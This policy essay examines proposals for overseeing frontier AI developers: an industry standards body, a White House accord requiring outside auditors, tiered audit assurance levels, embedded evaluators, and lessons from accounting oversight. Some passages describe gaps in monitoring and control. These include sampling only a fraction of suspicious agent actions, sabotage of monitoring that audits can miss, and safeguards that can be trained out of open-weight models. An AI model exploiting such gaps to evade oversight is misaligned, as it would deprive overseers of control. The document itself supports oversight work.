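A standards body that only some companies join can still be useful, even though Amodei correctly argues that the public is at risk if even one company defects. Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then about 11.4%. It falls to 8.7% if three of them join a body that halves their risk, and to 5.9% if all six join.

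The estimated risk is much higher if outsiders react. Suppose the members' extra tests delay their models, and the other three developers rush to take their customers. If each outsider's risk rises from 2% to 3%, the overall chance of an accident returns to 11.4%, the same as without SAFA. SAFA should therefore watch how its rules affect companies outside it, and large customers could help by asking outsiders for the same evidence that members provide.

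Some developers outside SAFA may have good reasons not to join. 李 reports industry concerns that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and exclude open-source developers from standard-setting. A $10 million set of tests would be a trivial expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would help most small developers. SAFA could also base test fees on revenue, so that a small company with a very capable model could afford them.

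### Open and foreign models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. Hassabis would apply his framework to open and closed models from any country. Open and closed models need different tests, however. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests on its own servers and improve the block after release. People who download an open model can train its safeguards away, and the developer can't recall their copies. Before an open model is released, testers should therefore measure what it can do with its safeguards removed.

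Developers of open models would see a stricter test for their models as another attempt by closed rivals to hold them back. SAFA could address this by applying the same limit to everyone, such as a limit on how much a model, as released, helps a novice make a biological weapon. A closed model with good safeguards might pass while an open model with the same abilities failed, but both developers would know why.

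Foreign developers are harder to reach. Google hoped that other governments would automatically accept models that FARO had verified. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would want an American, industry-funded body to set international standards, and would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. SAFA would be even harder to accept, because no government backs it. According to Stan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, two days before The Information reported the plan.

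Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down or adding costs. According to Stanton, Amodei would respond by combining domestic rules with strong controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on copying. SAFA could help its members with the last two, but export controls are a matter for governments. These measures might keep Chinese developers behind, but they wouldn't make Chinese models safer.

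If a foreign developer, such as a Chinese company, published a model's weights, SAFA could download them without anyone's permission, run the same tests that its members' models face, and warn cloud providers and large customers about what it found. The warning would come too late to keep the model away from criminals, but it could stop a bank or a hospital from relying on the model.

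## The White House accord and outside auditors for AI companies

SAFA would reportedly certify outside auditors, but six companies have promised to hire auditors before it opens. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page voluntary document that creates no new regulatory requirements. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

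### What the six companies promised

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company must have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
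- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Publicly listed companies already check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. The AI companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the four steps into law might later make sense.

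The accord set no dates. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed the following deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) takes from a White House statement.

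| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Have its own staff team checking model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Have appointed an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Have announced a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have set itself minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

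The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting by that date, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord doesn't give auditors a standard to work from. Each company writes its own internal standards, and must hire its auditor a month before those standards are due. The auditor then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control can pass if it works as the company designed it. Suppose a developer's software sends one in every thousand suspicious actions by its AI agents to a human reviewer, and nobody looks at the other 999. If the software does this reliably, the control is operating as intended.

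The accord also does not specify who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the biggest risks. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter auditor qualifications, but the gap is clear from the accord's text.

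The accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish, as Stan notes. A company could hire one on 31 December and receive the first findings two years later without missing a deadline. The findings go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish them, so the public might learn only that it has hired an auditor.

The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called them morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned could still get into trouble for deceiving customers, as TRUSTe did when it skipped its yearly checks. But that risk gives companies a reason to say little about their audits and no reason to commission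 good ones.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has different strengths. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, and they include the governments of France and Canada as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But they promise outside testing only "where appropriate", whereas every company in the accord must hire an auditor. The Paris Call also has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta signed only the accord, so a customer comparing them with Anthropic would have to weigh two sets of promises, with no penalty for breaking either.

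### What a real audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what an auditor should do. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with access to confidential information. The auditor also compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. Several of the contributors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of doing audits and an interest in the demand for them.

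They propose that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of weights or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of its best-known model can still give a wrong picture of the company. A developer might have excellent controls on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. Or it might change a filter the week after the audit, which would make the report out of date.

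The break-ins of 2026, for example, happened during tests, so an auditor who had examined only what customers could buy would have found nothing wrong.

An auditor also needs access that the company can't easily control. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors inspect training records, incident reports and minutes of meetings, interview staff, and run their own tests where the company can't watch them. Auditors could protect secrets by working on the company's premises or dividing the most sensitive material among themselves. When a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what it is withholding. Financial auditors can similarly decline to give a clean opinion if a client won't supply the evidence.

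Auditors need more than separate ownership to be independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it has audited. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend urgently looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

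Finally, audit results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing things, such as management, once or twice a year, return after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor what changes daily. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Four levels of assurance

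An "audited" label means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels measure the depth of the audit, not the safety of the company, so auditors could conclude with great confidence after a thorough audit that a developer's security is very poor.

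| Level | Length and access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks on one system. The auditor sends requests to the model and relies heavily on the company's statements. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in the paperwork | Differences between the paperwork and what staff do |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. The auditor sees some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs and records of past incidents, and interviews staff. | Carelessness, and test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems outside the sample, and secret training runs |
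| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor has full access, monitors continuously and may examine anything. | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sabotage of the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent. Several independent teams make surprise inspections and check the hardware for tampering. | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of |

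Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. An AAL-2 audit would therefore cost about as much as a good AI engineer earns in a year, by Thomas's estimate. All six signatories could almost certainly afford that, but a start-up might not, and Desai worries that expensive audits would leave small developers out.

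### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are protected against organised criminals, which is roughly RAND's SL3. The auditor should first clarify whether the claim also includes disloyal employees, because SL3 covers them too.

At AAL-1, the auditor would have a few weeks to send requests to the model and review whatever documents the company provided. Sending requests reveals how the model answers but almost nothing about who can copy its weights. The auditor would therefore depend on the security policy, a few interviews and a signed statement from the head of security. After three weeks, the auditor could honestly conclude only that nothing in the company's documents contradicted the claim. A customer who saw only the words "independently audited" might reasonably assume the audit had established much more.

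The developer might keep copies of the weights on eight storage systems, of which seven are well protected and the eighth is an old research server that 40 people can still log in to. If the security policy describes all eight as if they were the same, the AAL-1 auditor would miss the problem. An AAL-2 auditor who picked three of the eight at random and inspected them properly would have a 37.5% chance of including the old server.

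At AAL-3, the auditor would inspect all eight listed copies and search the company's network for others. Testers would then try to steal a dummy file of the same size using methods available to a criminal gang, such as fake login pages and stolen passwords. One of them might play a bribed employee. Afterwards, monitoring software would alert the auditor whenever someone made a new copy or gained access to an existing one.

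The auditor could then report that it had monitored every copy it could find for a year and that its testers had failed to steal one. That is far stronger evidence, though still not proof. A criminal might be more skilled than the testers, and an employee who controlled the monitoring software could hide a theft. The developer would also have to trust the auditor with details of its defences.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

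Two of the accord's signatories already give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

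| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Whatever each assessor's agreed scope covers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1. People who can attend meetings and read internal discussions may learn of a problem that nobody would have put in a document for an auditor. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of several organisations with different skills, such as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. But a fixed scope can leave gaps between the assessors, much as Madoff's fraud survived in a business that FINRA had no power to examine.

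The comparison with bank examiners makes these arrangements look stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. American bank regulators also rotate their resident examiners, because people who work beside bankers for years may start to see risks the way bankers do. Six evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff could likewise adopt the staff's view of risk.

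Anthropic's power to redact sounds narrower than OpenAI's, but readers can't check how either company uses it. Without revealing secrets, each report could include how much the company removed and whether the evaluator thinks the missing material would change a reader's conclusions. Publication delays should also have a limit, since a warning about a model is of little use once a newer one has replaced it.

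METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an organisation whose reputation depends on seeing the newest models still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is partly owned by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. Desai thinks assessors should disclose ties like this before they start.

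Neither arrangement is yet a full audit. METR can report what it finds, but there is no common standard by which it could pass or fail Anthropic, and two evaluators might disagree about what counts as adequate. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement, because no outside body checks its work.

### How the accounting oversight board inspects auditors

Auditors can fail as badly as the companies they check. DigiNotar's did, and so did Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, such as consulting. In 2002 Congress restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that registers, inspects and disciplines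 the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its rules and budget. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, not from the accounting firms. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones plus a few at random. They read the working papers and question the people who did the work, but don't repeat the whole audit. If an auditor accepted a retailer's figure of $80 million for unsold stock, the inspector would look for evidence that the auditor had counted samples in the warehouse and tested the prices rather than copied the retailer's spreadsheet.

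If the auditor signed off on the accounts without enough evidence, the PCAOB describes the failure in a public report but doesn't name the client. Criticisms of the audit firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to act quickly, though its clients may never learn about the problems.

The PCAOB found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately look for difficult audits, and an auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence, so these figures don't measure how many companies publish false accounts. Even so, a fifth is a high rate for the world's richest accounting firms, more than 20 years after inspections began. Nobody has comparable figures for AI evaluators,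 but such a young profession probably doesn't do better.

Inspections seem to help. Some countries used to keep the PCAOB's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but this is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

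### The limits of the accounting model

The PCAOB's inspectors can check an audit against detailed auditing standards, and the auditor can check the accounts against detailed accounting rules. AI auditing has no equivalent standards or rules. An inspector could confirm that an auditor had tested whether a model could help build a weapon, but might have no agreed way to judge whether the test was good enough.

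Timing is also a problem. The PCAOB usually inspects an audit after the auditor has signed it, and its report may appear a year or more later. That delay is tolerable for yearly accounts, but an AI model might be obsolete by then, so an overseer would have to examine some AI audits while they were under way. With only six signatories, it could review every audit.

Inspections lose their value if firms know in advance what inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. It used the lists to revise its working papers, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. AI evaluators, developers and overseers already recruit from the same small group of people with the skills for this work, which makes leaks more likely.

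Even a competent audit may not assess what the public assumes it does. KPMG approved the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank collapsed in March 2023. The auditor's job was to judge whether the accounts were fair, not whether depositors would panic. The public could easily misunderstand a certificate that a developer's controls are "operating as intended" in the same way.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee that an overseer will last. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. Still, the PCAOB can ban a firm from auditing listed companies, which must have an auditor. A private AI body could withdraw its approval from an evaluator, but under the accord a developer could keep using that evaluator.

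Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar non-profit for AI auditors. Government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. They suggest that, until then, AI companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for public reviews of how good the auditors are.

### Should a standards board come before the auditors?

Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that writing auditing standards for AI could do more harm than good if nobody keeps them up to date. AI changes quickly, so a fixed list of tests would soon measure outdated dangers, but companies would still receive reassuring certificates for passing it. Several rival lists would be worse, because a company could choose the one it was most likely to pass. They proposed a permanent board to keep revising the standards and auditing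 methods. Auditors would examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product, and the board would listen to people affected by AI. Accounting, aviation and nuclear power all have bodies that maintain their standards in this way.

Events in 2026 support the worry about rival standards. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters about AI oversight, two of which deal specifically with independent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published one of these in September with more than 200 signatures, and researchers at two American think tanks published the other in October with 141. Both called for shared standards, yet the organisers of the four letters had worked separately and few people had signed more than one. According to Desai, the American accountants' association and a company called AIUC have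 begun to sell a combined security report and certificate for AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Quarterly testing is an improvement on a yearly certificate, but the new product also adds another standard for developers to choose from.

The main reasons to start with auditors hired by the companies are practical. A board would need evidence about which tests find real problems, and that evidence comes from doing audits. METR can learn more from a few months inside Anthropic than a committee could by debating definitions. Waiting for a board would also leave the companies unchecked while models kept improving. The six signatories have already agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but no government or industry group has agreed to create a board.

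Temporary arrangements risk becoming permanent. Once a developer has a contract with an auditor it likes, it will probably resist a board that demands deeper access. Auditors may also resist if the new standards make their past work look superficial.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to reduce this danger without first defining a perfect AI audit. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported only 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. The auditors underreported because they wanted the factories to hire them again, not because they lacked standards. The state already had a clear limit and a standard way of measuring.

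For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to record a plant falsely as meeting a limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment combined all these changes, so it can't show which one mattered most. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a months-long study of an AI company. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor can matter even where the standards are clear.

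The six signatories could try the same thing in 2027. If each paid $1.1 million into a common fund, the fund would cover an AAL-2 audit of every company, at the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate, plus $100,000 per company for a second team to repeat part of the work. An independent administrator would choose the auditors, because a company that picks its own auditor can also drop it. Manheim and colleagues' board could then base its first standards on six comparable sets of findings, including a record of what the second team found that the first had missed.
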